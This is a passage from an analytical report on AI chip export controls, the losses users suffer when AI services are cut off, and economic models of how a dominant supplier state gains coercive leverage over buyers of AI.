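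The larger reward came in May 2025, when Trump visited Abu Dhabi. He and the Emirati president announced a data-centre campus there with five gigawatts of power, several times the size of most large AI sites. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. A fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies operating in the country. The Emirates agreed to bring their national security rules closer to American ones, prevent diversion of the chips, and invest in American data centres at least as large as those at home. In March they had promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years.

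Delivery was slower than the announcement suggested. That autumn, the press reported that Lutnick was holding back licences until the Emirati investments were firmer. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting rules. That was about a third of the 100,000 a year that Reuters' figures implied for the company. By delivering in instalments, the United States kept some of its leverage after the Emirates had agreed to its terms.

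The chips may not explain all of this. The Emirates rely on the United States for military protection and had wanted for years to become an AI power. They may also have had another kind of influence in Washington. In early 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that investors backed by Sheikh Tahnoon had bought almost half of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, days before Trump took office. The White House denied any conflict of interest.

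### Why the two countries answered differently

China's economy is about 35 times the size of the Emirates'. It has its own chip designers and factories, hundreds of thousands of engineers, and enough domestic customers to keep an inferior chip in production while its makers improve it. The Emirates have money, land and cheap energy, but only about 11 million people and no factory that can make AI chips.

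The Emirates' only plausible substitute was Huawei, which offered chips in the Gulf in 2025, apparently in small numbers. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and would probably sell most or all of them in China. The American controls thus also weakened the Emirates' bargaining position, because they left China short of chips to export.

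An earlier dispute suggests that the availability of substitutes mattered more than any general willingness to obey the United States. In December 2021 the Emirates suspended talks on buying American F-35 fighters after months of argument over security conditions, including American objections to Huawei equipment in the Emirati phone network. That same month they ordered 80 Rafale fighters from France. The Rafale is easier to detect on radar, but it was good enough for a country that disliked the American conditions, whereas nobody offered G42 a comparable substitute for American chips.

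China could also threaten American car plants and weapons makers. The Emirates' most useful counter-threat was to turn towards China, and it had some effect. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, argued that if the United States didn't sell chips to its friends, Huawei eventually would. His argument gave the Emirates reason to expect a good offer, though not an equal say. They got their chips, but most of the computing power on the planned campus would belong to American companies. Their dependence on the United States will grow as they build the campus. García-Herrero and Dutta describe most countries outside the United States and China as facing "inclusion on terms set unilaterally". The Emirates negotiated some of their terms, but they still need an American licence for each new batch of chips.

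The United States also made different demands. It asked G42 for something the company could tolerate giving up, but it told China, in effect, that it didn't want the country to have leading AI. No Chinese government could satisfy that demand by selling shares or replacing some routers, and China had little reason to comply because compliance wouldn't have restored the supply of chips.

### Whether the controls protect a lead or speed up substitution

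Huang has long argued that the controls help Nvidia's Chinese rivals. In October 2025 he said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. Money that Chinese companies would have spent on Nvidia's products now pays for Huawei's research, and programmers who would have written for Nvidia's software learn Huawei's instead. Chinese experts make a similar argument in Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026). Both sources have an interest in the argument, since Nvidia wants the sales and Global Times is Chinese state media, but the mechanism is plausible.

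It is less clear how much of the substitution the controls caused. China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, and self-sufficiency was official policy years before the first AI chip ban. When the United States allowed H20 sales again, Beijing discouraged companies from buying the chip. A government that turns down permitted chips to protect its own industry might well have pushed Nvidia out eventually even without controls.

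The case for the controls rests on how much computing power China can produce. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated in December 2025 that the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, and would be about 17 times as powerful by late 2027. He expected Huawei's total output in 2026 to provide about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's. Without EUV machines, SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has to print fine circuits in several passes on older equipment, which is slower and ruins more chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine, and that people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for it to produce working chips.

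The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had failed to train a new model on Huawei's chips and had gone back to Nvidia's. Rhodium Group writes that leading Chinese developers repeatedly name lack of computing power as a main obstacle to competing at the frontier. It also writes that American chip controls keep China's total computing power well below America's.

Yet Chinese models are only months behind American ones. Kimi K3 got more than half as far as the best American models in the simulated cyberattack of July 2026, and Rhodium Group expected China to match Mythos "within months". The gap in models can be small despite a twentyfold gap in chip production because a company needs far fewer chips to train one good model than to serve it to hundreds of millions of people. Chinese developers also train their models on the answers of American ones, smuggle in chips and rent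 others abroad.

The November 2026 rule tests how much the rented chips matter. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, had forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from foreign data centres and another 7% from smuggling, the Straits Times reports. If the United States closed both routes, China would have about 60% of the forecast amount, unless its own factories made up the difference. Smugglers and shell companies will presumably still provide some computing power.

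Whether the controls are worthwhile also depends on how long the American lead has to last. If the next two or three years of AI development matter most, a large chip shortage in China during those years could justify creating a strong competitor in the 2030s. But if AI spreads slowly and countries gain mainly by using it, the United States may have given up its largest foreign market for a temporary lead.

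Denying China chips also conflicts with keeping leverage over it, because a seller can threaten to withhold only what the buyer is still getting. A complete ban would do the most to hold China back, but it would leave Washington with no chip sales to cut off. Lutnick's policy of selling older chips would have given the United States more to take away later, though every shipment strengthens China's AI in the meantime.

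## What users lost when AI services stopped working

A threat to withhold AI is only as strong as the loss the customer expects. Researchers have measured losses in a few cases, including a national ban, the June 2026 suspension of Fable 5 and hundreds of ordinary outages. Most losses were smaller than talk of kill switches would suggest, but the users nearly always had another model to turn to or good reason to expect the first one back.

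### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and Italians didn't get it back until the end of the month. Programmers in Italy lost access overnight while those in neighbouring countries kept it, so economists could compare the two groups.

The first results came out while the ban was still in force. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) studied over 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared the change in Italian users' activity after the ban with the change in Austria and France over the same days, a method called difference-in-differences. On the first two business days, Italians who listed an employer or other organisation were about half as likely as usual to release a finished version of their software, though only about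 2.4% of users did so on a normal day. Releases soon recovered, and three broader measures of activity showed no significant change.

The halving does not appear in the next version of the paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). It used data on more than 36,000 programmers, added Spain to the comparison and covered four working days on either side of the ban. Overall output did not change significantly. Experienced programmers (those with accounts from before 2017) closed somewhat fewer "issues", which are bug reports and requests, though the evidence for this is weak. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two business days, and project owners accepted more of their work. ChatGPT's mistakes may have been slowing novices down, since novices were worse at spotting them. Kreitmeir and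 Raschky concede that ChatGPT may also just have been a distraction.

Some Italians got round the ban. Google searches about VPNs, which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped on the first working day. Use of Tor bridges, hidden entrances to a network that disguises its users' location, rose by about 9% over the week. GitHub Copilot, which also ran on OpenAI's technology, kept working throughout. The study therefore measures a leaky ban on one product. (A VPN can defeat a block based on location, but it wouldn't reopen an account that the provider had closed.)

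Four days may also be too short to see much of an effect. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it. Productivity, measured by the number of new projects, code changes and proposed changes, fell by 6.4%. Programmers' use of languages new to them fell by 8.4%. These are averages over everyone, including people who had never used ChatGPT. If a third of the programmers were using it, the productivity loss among those users would be about 19%.

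Bonabi and colleagues also found that novices lost the most productivity, the opposite of the earlier result. Both findings could be right if novices were better off without bad advice for a few days and then missed the help. The benefit that Kreitmeir and Raschky found was already shrinking by the end of the week they studied. Neither study tests this explanation. ChatGPT was also less than five months old then, so the Italian figures are weak evidence about programmers who now have an agent write whole pieces of software.

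### Programmers who lost Fable 5

The June 2026 suspension is a better guide to current work, and users could not get around it with a VPN. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) tracked 297 programmers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days and compared them with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 and never used Fable 5. The main measure was the share of their pull requests (proposals to add code to a project) that were merged (accepted) within a week.

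Most of the Fable 5 users moved to Opus 4.8. Their merge rate was 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable 5 than without it, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −1.4 to +4.3, so the true effect could easily be zero. They didn't slow down either, each opening an average of 4.8 pull requests a day before Fable 5 came out, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 after it ended.

Merges are only a rough measure of a model's value, though. Projects had accepted about 93% of these programmers' pull requests even before Fable 5, which left little room for a better model to raise the rate. In a sample that Hua checked, the programmers had merged 95% of the accepted requests themselves. The figures therefore don't measure the quality of the code, or how long someone spent correcting Opus 4.8's work before accepting it. Hua thinks the effect was small because programmers mostly give AI agents tasks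 that the older model could already do.

After access returned, 27% of the group's pull requests named Fable 5, down from 82% before the order. Perhaps many in the group had found that they didn't need it. But it had also returned with a usage cap and a stricter safeguard, which made it less attractive.

The users in the study had used Fable 5 for no more than three days before losing it, and all of them could keep the same programming tool and supplier. Hua's result is good evidence that losing the best model matters little when users can select the second best from a menu. Losing every Claude model would have meant changing suppliers, and probably tools as well.

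### Why trading programs kept running during outages

Wenbin Wu's *AIDA* (2026) catalogues 709 disruptions affecting developers at 17 model companies between January 2025 and October 2026, each lasting between an hour and a day. At least one company had such a disruption in about 14% of all hours.

Wu then looked at people who run automated trading programs on Ethereum, a public blockchain. Many of these programs do arbitrage, which means buying a token on one exchange and selling it for more on another within the same transaction. The blockchain records both the installation of new programs and their later trades, so Wu could separate building software from using it.

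During hours when OpenAI was down, operators installed new trading programs at 0.68 times the normal rate (95% confidence interval 0.48 to 0.94). Programs that were already running kept working, and across the outages of all 17 companies they made arbitrage trades at 0.99 times the normal rate. On Base, a second blockchain, operators installed new programs at 0.76 times the normal rate during OpenAI's outages, while trading held steady.

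The difference arises because a trading program has to decide in milliseconds and a hosted model takes several seconds to answer, so the program can't query one before each trade. Its operator apparently needs AI to write and test the program, but not to run it. Other customers are in the same position if a model wrote their payroll system or website. If the provider cuts them off, they keep the software but lose the AI's help in repairing and improving it.

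A business whose product sends every customer's question to a model is much more exposed, because the product stops working when the model does. AI agents have the same weakness. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) counts 23 cases in which a project rejected an agent's work because of problems on the provider's side. Some agents had become unreachable or produced faulty output, and in at least one case GitHub Copilot had reached its request limit.

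Wu couldn't see which operators used AI tools, so the link to the outages is indirect. The same operators kept installing other kinds of program at close to the normal rate, which supports the link, since a general disturbance should have reduced those installations too. But liquidations, in which a program repays part of a borrower's debt in exchange for discounted collateral, ran at between a fifth and a half of their normal level during outages, which doesn't fit this pattern. Liquidations happen in bursts when prices move sharply, so the outages may have coincided with calm markets, but Wu leaves the question open.

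### Four days without a chatbot

*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines what it is like to work without AI, which GitHub and blockchain records can't show. The researchers asked heavy users in South Korea to give up language models for four working days and keep a diary. Ten people completed the study: six students, a junior developer, an English teacher, a content creator and a DJ.

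Participants put tasks off, dropped some altogether and lowered their standards on others. One graduate student stopped polishing her English emails to her professor. Web searches that used to seem easy now felt like hard work. Several people were reluctant to ask colleagues for help because they didn't want to be a nuisance, although two who did ask found people more helpful than the chatbot. Participants also said they understood their work better and felt it was more their own.

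Ten volunteers chosen for their heavy use can't represent office workers in general. The study had no comparison group and didn't measure output. Participants knew when the four days would end, and those who would have lost the most could decline to take part. One undergraduate said she wouldn't have taken part if she'd had a coding assignment due that week.

A customer deciding whether to resist a supplier has only its own estimate of what it would lose. The participants often underestimated how long their work would take without AI, and managers who make the same mistake may defy a supplier they can't do without. Managers could also overestimate the loss. Fable 5 beat Opus 4.8 by about 11 points on a well-known programming test, and a manager who took that gap as a measure of lost work would have feared the June suspension far more than Hua's results justify.

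### Whether people get worse at working alone

Users who have relied on AI for a long time may have lost some of the skill they had before. If so, a cut-off would leave them less capable than they were before they started using it, and the damage would be greater the longer they had used the service.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres and counted only examinations done without AI. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 such examinations in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months afterwards.

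The doctors may well have come to rely on the computer to catch what they missed. But the study compares one period with a later one, without a control group, so the difference could have other causes. The patients examined without AI in the second period may have been healthier, or the season may have mattered. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, gave a similar warning in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). The review found no other direct evidence of such a decline in doctors' unaided performance. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a different colonoscopy study, interprets that study's results as a reassuring sign that doctors learn from the AI over time.

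Randomised experiments avoid the problem of changing patients and seasons. In one from *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 168 people worked on reading-comprehension problems, about half of them with an AI assistant. The researchers then took the assistant away. On the last three problems, people who had been given the assistant solved 76%, compared with 89% for those who had worked alone throughout, and they skipped more problems. The AI almost certainly caused the difference, but the experiment was too short for people to lose their reading skills. The assistant had probably made them less willing to struggle with a hard question, and that could wear off much faster than a loss of skill.

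Some people keep what AI has taught them after they lose access to it. Wu cites research by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond on customer-support agents who had used an AI assistant for several months. When the assistant went down, they kept the faster pace they had reached with it, apparently because they had absorbed its way of handling calls. Whether longer use makes a cut-off more harmful therefore seems to depend on whether people learned from the AI or only handed work to it. So far, there is little evidence of lasting harm to skills.

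### From a short outage to a permanent cut-off

People can postpone work during an outage and catch up afterwards. Wu estimated that when OpenAI or Anthropic is down for eight hours, the number of operators installing new trading programs falls to 67% of normal that day, 82% the next day and 66% the day after, then rises to 123% on the fourth day. Over the four days, the number averages about 15% below normal, roughly half the first day's drop. One of the Korean students similarly saved up tasks until the study was over. Users can't wait for service to return after a permanent cut-off, so a short outage can understate the loss.

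But an outage can also make the loss from a permanent cutoff look larger than it would be. Few customers switch suppliers because a service is down for an afternoon. If they know it is gone for good, they will look for a replacement, and their daily losses will shrink once the replacement works.

Suppose a team produces 100 units of work a day with its usual model and 60 without it. Switching to another supplier's model would take 20 working days and bring output back to 90. In a one-day outage, the team loses 40 units but makes up 30 later, for a net loss of 10. In the first year of a permanent cut-off (250 working days), it would lose 40 units a day for 20 days and then 10 a day for 230 days, or 3,100 in all. Multiplying the outage's net loss by 250 would underestimate this total at 2,500, and multiplying the loss on the day itself by 250 would overestimate it more than threefold, at 10,000.

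These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why an outage study needs to follow its users for some time after service returns. They also leave out the slower losses that occur when software keeps running after a cut-off but gradually falls behind. A trading program, for example, may no longer make money after six months if its owner's rivals can still use AI to improve theirs.

Some losses are permanent because companies retire old models. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, many users campaigned to keep it. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorts the reasons they gave in their posts. The lack of an equivalent alternative accounted for 17% of the reasons. Nearly half concerned trust and attachment, the model's style, or the personal support it gave users and the history they shared with it. The posts come from people upset enough to protest, and they don't measure lost work. But they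 suggest that a substitute can score higher on every test and still not replace what a user valued.

None of these studies covers a customer who loses every good model at once. In Italy programmers still had Copilot, Fable 5's users had Opus 4.8, and when OpenAI was down its customers could usually try Anthropic. If the US government ordered all American companies to stop serving a country, users there would be left with whatever models they could get elsewhere. Trials that compare people who have AI with people who don't may be a better guide to this worst case. *AI and jobs* (Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI raised productivity by 20–60% in controlled experiments and by 15–30% in field experiments, with generally smaller gains in natural experiments such as the Italian ban. A worker who had gained 30% and then lost all AI would produce about 23% less, if they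 could still do the job as well as they did before they had AI.

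## How leverage changes with market share and substitutes

Most people who have lost access to an AI service so far had a good alternative and lost little. Economists have modelled how a buyer's losses grow as one state controls more of the supply and the remaining suppliers become poorer substitutes. They find that controlling half a market gives a state surprisingly little leverage, but the last few percentage points of market share add a great deal.

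### A demand and a choice

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, model a dominant state, or hegemon, that uses access to its products to pressure foreign firms. Every government first sets taxes, subsidies and restrictions for its own firms, and can't change them later. The hegemon then offers each foreign firm continued access to all its usual inputs if the firm pays money, changes what it buys or makes a political concession. A firm that refuses loses everything the hegemon supplies and has to use the best substitutes it can find.

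A firm accepts if

$$V_{\text{in}} - T \ge V_{\text{out}}$$

where $V_{\text{in}}$ is its profit with access, $T$ is the cost of the demand, and $V_{\text{out}}$ is its profit without access. Leverage is the gap between $V_{\text{in}}$ and $V_{\text{out}}$. A firm that would earn 100 with access and 90 without it will accept any demand that costs up to 10. This is the earlier decision rule with the uncertainty taken out, since refusing always brings a cut-off and complying always prevents one.

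The dominant state demands the whole 10, so the firm ends up with 90 whatever it does. The firm's government therefore wants to raise the 90, while the dominant state wants to widen the gap by making access more valuable or the alternatives worse. For example, the dominant state might press foreign firms to use less of a home-grown substitute, or sell its own product cheaply to keep substitutes from developing. Clayton and colleagues suggest that a state like China could subsidise its exports for this last reason.

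In the model, the threat to cut off a firm is believable because each firm is too small for its loss to noticeably hurt the dominant state. This fairly describes a Kenyan bank that uses an American AI model, but not the European Union as a whole.

A state can also threaten to withhold several things at once. The underlying theory, set out in Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger's *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (2026), treats these "joint threats" as the main source of such power. A foreign bank that defies Washington on one matter might lose access to both dollar payments and American technology. Threats work best when the inputs being withheld are widely used, valuable to buyers and hard to replace.

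### What a withdrawal does to the buyer's costs

Suppose a country buys a product from several foreign suppliers, and the dominant state withdraws the ones it controls. The buyers can get the same useful output from the remaining suppliers only at a higher cost. In the model, that cost rises by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-\omega}\right)^{\frac{1}{\sigma-1}}$$

where $\omega$ is the share of spending on foreign suppliers that the dominant state controls, and $\sigma$ measures how easily buyers can replace one foreign supplier with another. If $\sigma$ is high, the suppliers are nearly interchangeable. As it falls towards 1, every one of them becomes indispensable.

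Clayton and colleagues use a $\sigma$ of 6 for goods and most services. With that value, losing suppliers with an 85% share multiplies the cost by 1.46, and losing suppliers with a 95% share multiplies it by 1.82. For financial services they use 1.78, because banks find it hard to replace one payment or clearing service with another. The same two shares then multiply the cost by about 11 and about 47. (A factor of 47 isn't a forecast of anybody's bill. It means that the remaining suppliers are such poor replacements that buyers would mostly go without.)

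This is why finance matters so much to American power. Most countries spend little on foreign financial services, but the United States and its allies often control more than 80% or 90% of the services those countries buy from abroad. Using 2019 data, Clayton and colleagues find that American power relies heavily on finance, while nearly all of China's comes from manufacturing.

They give no value of $\sigma$ for AI models, and a single value would probably mislead, because $\sigma$ depends on the task. Programmers who lost access to Fable 5 got about as much code accepted with Opus 4.8, which suggests that $\sigma$ is high for everyday programming. It must be lower for defending a network, since the best American models got much further than Kimi K3 in a simulated attack.

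### From higher costs to lost profits

A rise in the cost of AI matters more to a firm that uses a lot of it, and less to one that has a good supplier at home. The simplified version of the formula that Clayton and colleagues take to the data includes both effects. For a single sector, the lost profit is

$$\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\cdot s\cdot\frac{1}{1-\varsigma}\cdot\log\!\left(1-F+F\,(1-\omega)^{\frac{\varsigma-1}{\sigma-1}}\right)$$

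Here $s$ is the share of the buyer's input spending that goes to this sector, and $F$ is the share of that spending that goes abroad. The symbol $\varsigma$ measures how easily buyers can replace foreign suppliers with domestic ones, while $\sigma$ measures how easily they can replace one foreign supplier with another. The symbol $\beta$ is the percentage by which output rises when a firm uses 1% more of every input. A lower $\beta$ means larger profits, which cushion the firm against higher costs. The logarithm is natural.

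Suppose a buyer spends 5% of its input budget on AI ($s = 0.05$), and 90% of that goes abroad ($F = 0.9$). Let $\beta = 0.8$, $\sigma = 6$ and $\varsigma = \sigma/2 = 3$, as Clayton and colleagues assume. The values of $s$ and $F$ are invented, and applying the $\sigma$ for ordinary goods to AI is also an assumption.

If the dominant state controls 95% of the foreign supply, the bracket comes to about 0.37, and its logarithm is −0.99. Multiplying by $1/(1-3)$ gives 0.495, which means that AI becomes about 64% more expensive for this buyer. AI is only a twentieth of its spending, so its total costs rise by about 2.5%. The first fraction in the formula equals 4, and it turns that rise into a loss of 9.9 log points of profit. (Log points are close to percentages when the change is small. This one is a fall of 9.4%.)

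The table gives the loss in log points for other values.

| Share of foreign supply withdrawn ($\omega$) | Starting values | More domestic supply ($F = 0.6$) | Poorer substitutes ($\sigma = 3$, $\varsigma = 1.5$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 9.9 | 5.4 | 25.7 |
| 0.85 | 6.5 | 3.8 | 16.6 |
| 0.50 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 6.2 |

The last column shows what might happen if the leading models pulled further ahead. Customers would buy more of them, which raises $\omega$. But $\sigma$ would also fall once the other models could no longer do the same jobs, and that could matter more than the rise in $\omega$. With a 95% share, halving both measures of substitution raises the loss from 9.9 log points to 25.7. If the other models caught up instead, the dominant state could lose most of its leverage even while keeping its whole market share.

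These are losses of profit, not of national income. The formula holds wages and other domestic incomes fixed, so the loss to a whole country would be much smaller, perhaps a fifth as large with these values.

Leverage also depends on who is making the threat. A Brazilian company might spend 40% of its foreign AI budget with one American provider, 55% with two other American providers and 5% with a Chinese one. With the starting values, a cut-off by the first provider would cost the company about 1.8 log points of profit. The US government could withdraw all three American providers, which would cost it 9.9 log points.

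Allies can raise the share further. Clayton and colleagues calculate that American power rises considerably if a group including Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and the euro countries joins in. For advanced chips this is the more realistic case, since Taiwan makes them with Dutch machines. An ally that refuses to take part can therefore weaken the threat for everyone.

### Why a small rival matters

Suppose the buyer in the table moves a tenth of its foreign AI spending from the dominant state's suppliers to a rival's, so that their shares go from 95% and 5% to 85% and 15%. The dominant state's leverage falls by a third, from 9.9 log points to 6.5, while the rival's rises only from 0.2 to 0.6. The buyer therefore faces much less pressure from the dominant state and only slightly more from the rival. If the dominant state had started with a 50% share, the same move would have reduced its leverage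 by only 0.6 log points.

Clayton and colleagues calculate that a small or medium-sized country could use a Chinese alternative to the dollar with a tenth of the market to withstand much of the pressure from the United States and its allies. Their result contradicts the claim, sometimes made in Washington, that the dollar is so dominant that an alternative of this size would hardly matter.

The calculation treats the buyer as too small to affect anyone's prices, so a rival can always serve it. If an AI provider cuts off a whole region, however, the rival's spare capacity matters as much as its market share. A European provider with a tenth of the market could probably take on one bank that had lost Claude, but it would need a great many idle chips to take on every bank in Europe in the same week.

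### When every country builds its own substitute

Foreign governments can anticipate this leverage, and they may overreact to it. Clayton and colleagues model a payment system that becomes more useful as more banks join it. Each government expects the dominant state to take all the gains from using the system, so it bans the system at home and subsidises a domestic one. In the simplest version of the model, every country does this, and all of them end up worse off than if no state could coerce the others.

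Each government ignores how its decision to leave affects other countries. When one country leaves, the shared system becomes less useful to those that remain, which gives them more reason to leave too. The paper calls this a "fragmentation doom loop".

AI has only some of these features. A law firm's model doesn't directly get better when other law firms use it. But training a model costs about the same whether a million people use it or a hundred million. If ten governments each spent $5 billion on a national model, they would spend $50 billion in total, and all ten models might be worse than one they could have built together for $20 billion.

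Clayton and colleagues acknowledge that complete separation is an extreme result, and their more general model doesn't require it. Under that model, a government has no reason to interfere if neither prices nor the quality of a substitute depend on how much the country uses it. Interference makes most sense where one state controls nearly the whole market and the substitute would improve with use. Leverage falls quickly as a very high market share starts to shrink, so a country can gain much of the available security by moving a modest amount of its spending to a substitute.

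### What a dominant supplier gains by restraint

The dominant state also loses if every country stops using its service. Suppose the service is worth 10 to a country, while a domestic substitute would be worth 7 if the country had built it up in advance and only 5 if it had neglected it. If the country relies on the foreign service, the dominant state can demand 5 and leave the country with 5. The country does better to build the substitute and keep 7, in which case the dominant state gets nothing.

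If the dominant state can bind itself never to take more than 2, the country keeps 8, so it stays, and both sides are better off. Clayton and colleagues see international bodies such as the World Trade Organization partly in this way. A powerful country may gain from rules that bind only itself, because they make other countries willing to depend on it.

The promise has to be believable, but the United States offered nearly the opposite in June 2026, when Lutnick kept the power to reimpose his controls on Claude and set no criteria for using it. That flexibility may be useful in an emergency, but it gives a foreign ministry little reason to expect the next demand to be small.

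### Pressing firms instead of their government

If Washington wants to stop a Dutch company from selling to China, it can threaten either the company or the Dutch government. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) explains when each is the better choice.

Suppose ten hospitals use both an American model and a European one. The American model is worth 3 to each of them. The European model is worth 5 to each while they all use it, since they share the cost of adapting it, but only 2 to a hospital using it alone. The US government tells each hospital to drop the European model or lose the American one. A hospital that expects the others to comply would lose 2 by complying and 3 by refusing, so it complies. If all ten reason this way, together they give up a European model worth 50 to keep an American one worth 30.

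Their government would refuse the same demand because it would count the full loss of 50. Pressing firms is therefore more effective than pressing the government, since each firm ignores the harm it does to the others by giving in.

But suppose the country's banks would also lose 40 without American models, and have never used the European one. Threatening the banks directly achieves nothing, since they have no European model to drop. If Washington instead threatens the government that it will cut off both hospitals and banks, the country would lose 70 by refusing and only 50 by complying, so the government tells the hospitals to comply. Pressure on a government works better than direct pressure when the dominant state has power over one part of an economy and wants a change in another.

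Much like the hospitals, the human rights groups that stopped helping the International Criminal Court may each have been protecting themselves sensibly, but each departure weakened the court and made the remaining groups more conspicuous.

Clayton and colleagues assume that a government stands by while a foreign state threatens its firms, and that it can direct those firms freely when it chooses to. Neither assumption quite holds in a democracy. They also suggest that the argument would apply to a bloc such as the EU, with member countries in place of firms. A member that gives in alone may ignore the harm to the others, but if the bloc bargains as one, the dominant state can also use its hold over one member to win concessions from another.

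### Who imposes sanctions on whom

Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2026) used a different model to check part of this reasoning against the historical record. In *Economic Power in International Trade*, they separately simulated a halt in trade between each of the 3,160 pairs among 80 economies. They kept prices fixed and assumed that 30% of the displaced trade would find no replacement, so their results describe the immediate aftermath. They define the stronger economy in each pair as the one that would lose the smaller share of its economic activity.

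Most relationships were very unequal. In the median pair, a break would make one side lose more than four times as large a share of its economic activity as the other. The United States was the stronger side against all 79 other economies, and China against 78. If the two broke with each other, China would lose about 1.4% of its activity and the United States about 0.6%.

The larger economy was the stronger side in 94% of pairs, largely because the same loss is a smaller share of a larger economy. But among economies within a factor of two of each other in size, the smaller one was stronger in 23% of pairs, often because of what the two sides bought. Korea's economy is a third larger than Australia's, but it buys Australian oil, gas, coal and ores that its factories can't easily do without. Losing a dollar of those purchases would cost Korea about $4.60 of economic activity, while losing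 a dollar of sales would cost Australia about $1.70. An AI model that a firm has built into its work is more like these inputs than like a consumer product, because the firm can't easily do without it.

Bhattathiripad and Veetil looked at 36 cases between 1998 and 2022 in which one or more governments started restricting trade with a target. The stronger side started it in 32 of them. If strength made no difference, the chance of such a lopsided result would be about one in a million. The four exceptions all followed a territorial or other political shock, and in two of them the sides were almost evenly matched. Pakistan's restrictions on India in 2019 were the clearest case of a weaker country acting first.

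They found the same pattern in a larger collection, the Global Sanctions Data Base, where the stronger side imposed the sanctions in 170 of 185 episodes. In 71% of those episodes, the share of its economy that the target stood to lose was at least nine times the sender's. Only 31% of all country pairs are that unequal.

The coin-toss comparison makes the result look a little better than it is. The United States and China started 17 of the 36 restrictions, and since they are stronger than almost everyone, they were almost certain to be the stronger side. The other governments still acted from the stronger side in 16 of their 19 cases. More importantly, the record shows who starts a fight but doesn't show whether the target gives in. In six of the nine recorded retaliations, the weaker side hit back at the country or group that had acted first.

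Figures for broad industries can miss the leverage a country gets from a few materials, as China's use of rare earths shows. Bhattathiripad and Veetil, using 50 broad industries, rank China as the weaker side against the United States. But in 2025, China's threat to withhold a few metals got Washington to suspend a new restriction.

### Threats and imposed sanctions

Whether targets give in is harder to measure. The New York Times (2022) reported that, in the same sanctions database, governments had completely achieved about 35% of the aims of their sanctions. Yoto Yotov and Constantinos Syropoulos, two of the economists who worked on the data, cautioned that such figures depend on someone's judgment of what a sanction was for and whether it worked.

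That figure leaves out the targets that yield most easily, because they give in to the threat alone. Suppose a government makes 100 demands and 40 targets give in at once. It imposes sanctions on the other 60, and 20 of those eventually give in. Its imposed sanctions have worked a third of the time, but its demands have worked 60% of the time.

Another database, covering threatened and imposed sanctions up to 2005, does show a higher overall success rate when it includes threats. The political scientist T. Clifton Morgan, who helped build it, writes that sanctions look much more useful at the threat stage (Morgan, 2025, *Sanction threats*). *Success of economic sanctions threats* finds that threats work much better when the sanctions would cost the target more, as the theory predicts. Threats also gain an advantage over imposed sanctions when the target doubts the sender's resolve less, and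 when the sender's leaders would suffer more politically at home for bluffing.

Substitutes should also matter. Kavaklı, Chatagnier and Hatipoğlu (2020) argue in *The power to hurt and the effectiveness of international sanctions* that each side's ability to limit its losses depends on what it can produce at home and where it has an advantage in exports.

These findings suggest that a supplier could have a lot of influence without cutting anyone off. But even a list of threats leaves out governments that dropped a plan before anyone threatened them. Threats may also look successful because governments tend to make them over demands they expect the target to accept.

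### What the formulas leave out

Clayton and colleagues' formula describes what happens once firms have had time to rearrange their purchases, so it leaves out the first days of a cut-off, which can be the worst. A formula based on spending would assign almost no importance to Nexperia's cheap diodes, yet a shortage of them stopped car production. A hospital that spends very little on AI could face similar disruption if its admissions system relied on a model.

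Bhattathiripad and Veetil cover the short run, but their yearly trade data can't show how many hours a business can survive without a service. Neither model allows for a buyer that misjudges its own dependence, or for a supplier that cuts off customers who have done what it asked.

Pride and domestic politics are missing as well. Kranz (2026), in *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security*, adds a simple version of both. A rival threatens to disrupt trade, and the two governments bargain. Each comes under political pressure from shortages at home and from exporters who have lost their customers. The defending country gives up a concession worth

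$$x = \tfrac{1}{2}(L_{\text{defender}} - L_{\text{rival}})$$

where each $L$ is the pressure on that government. The rival doesn't bother to make the threat unless it expects $x$ to be positive. Kranz also assumes a norm against giving in to coercion, which lets supplies fall by a certain percentage before the public starts blaming its own leaders.

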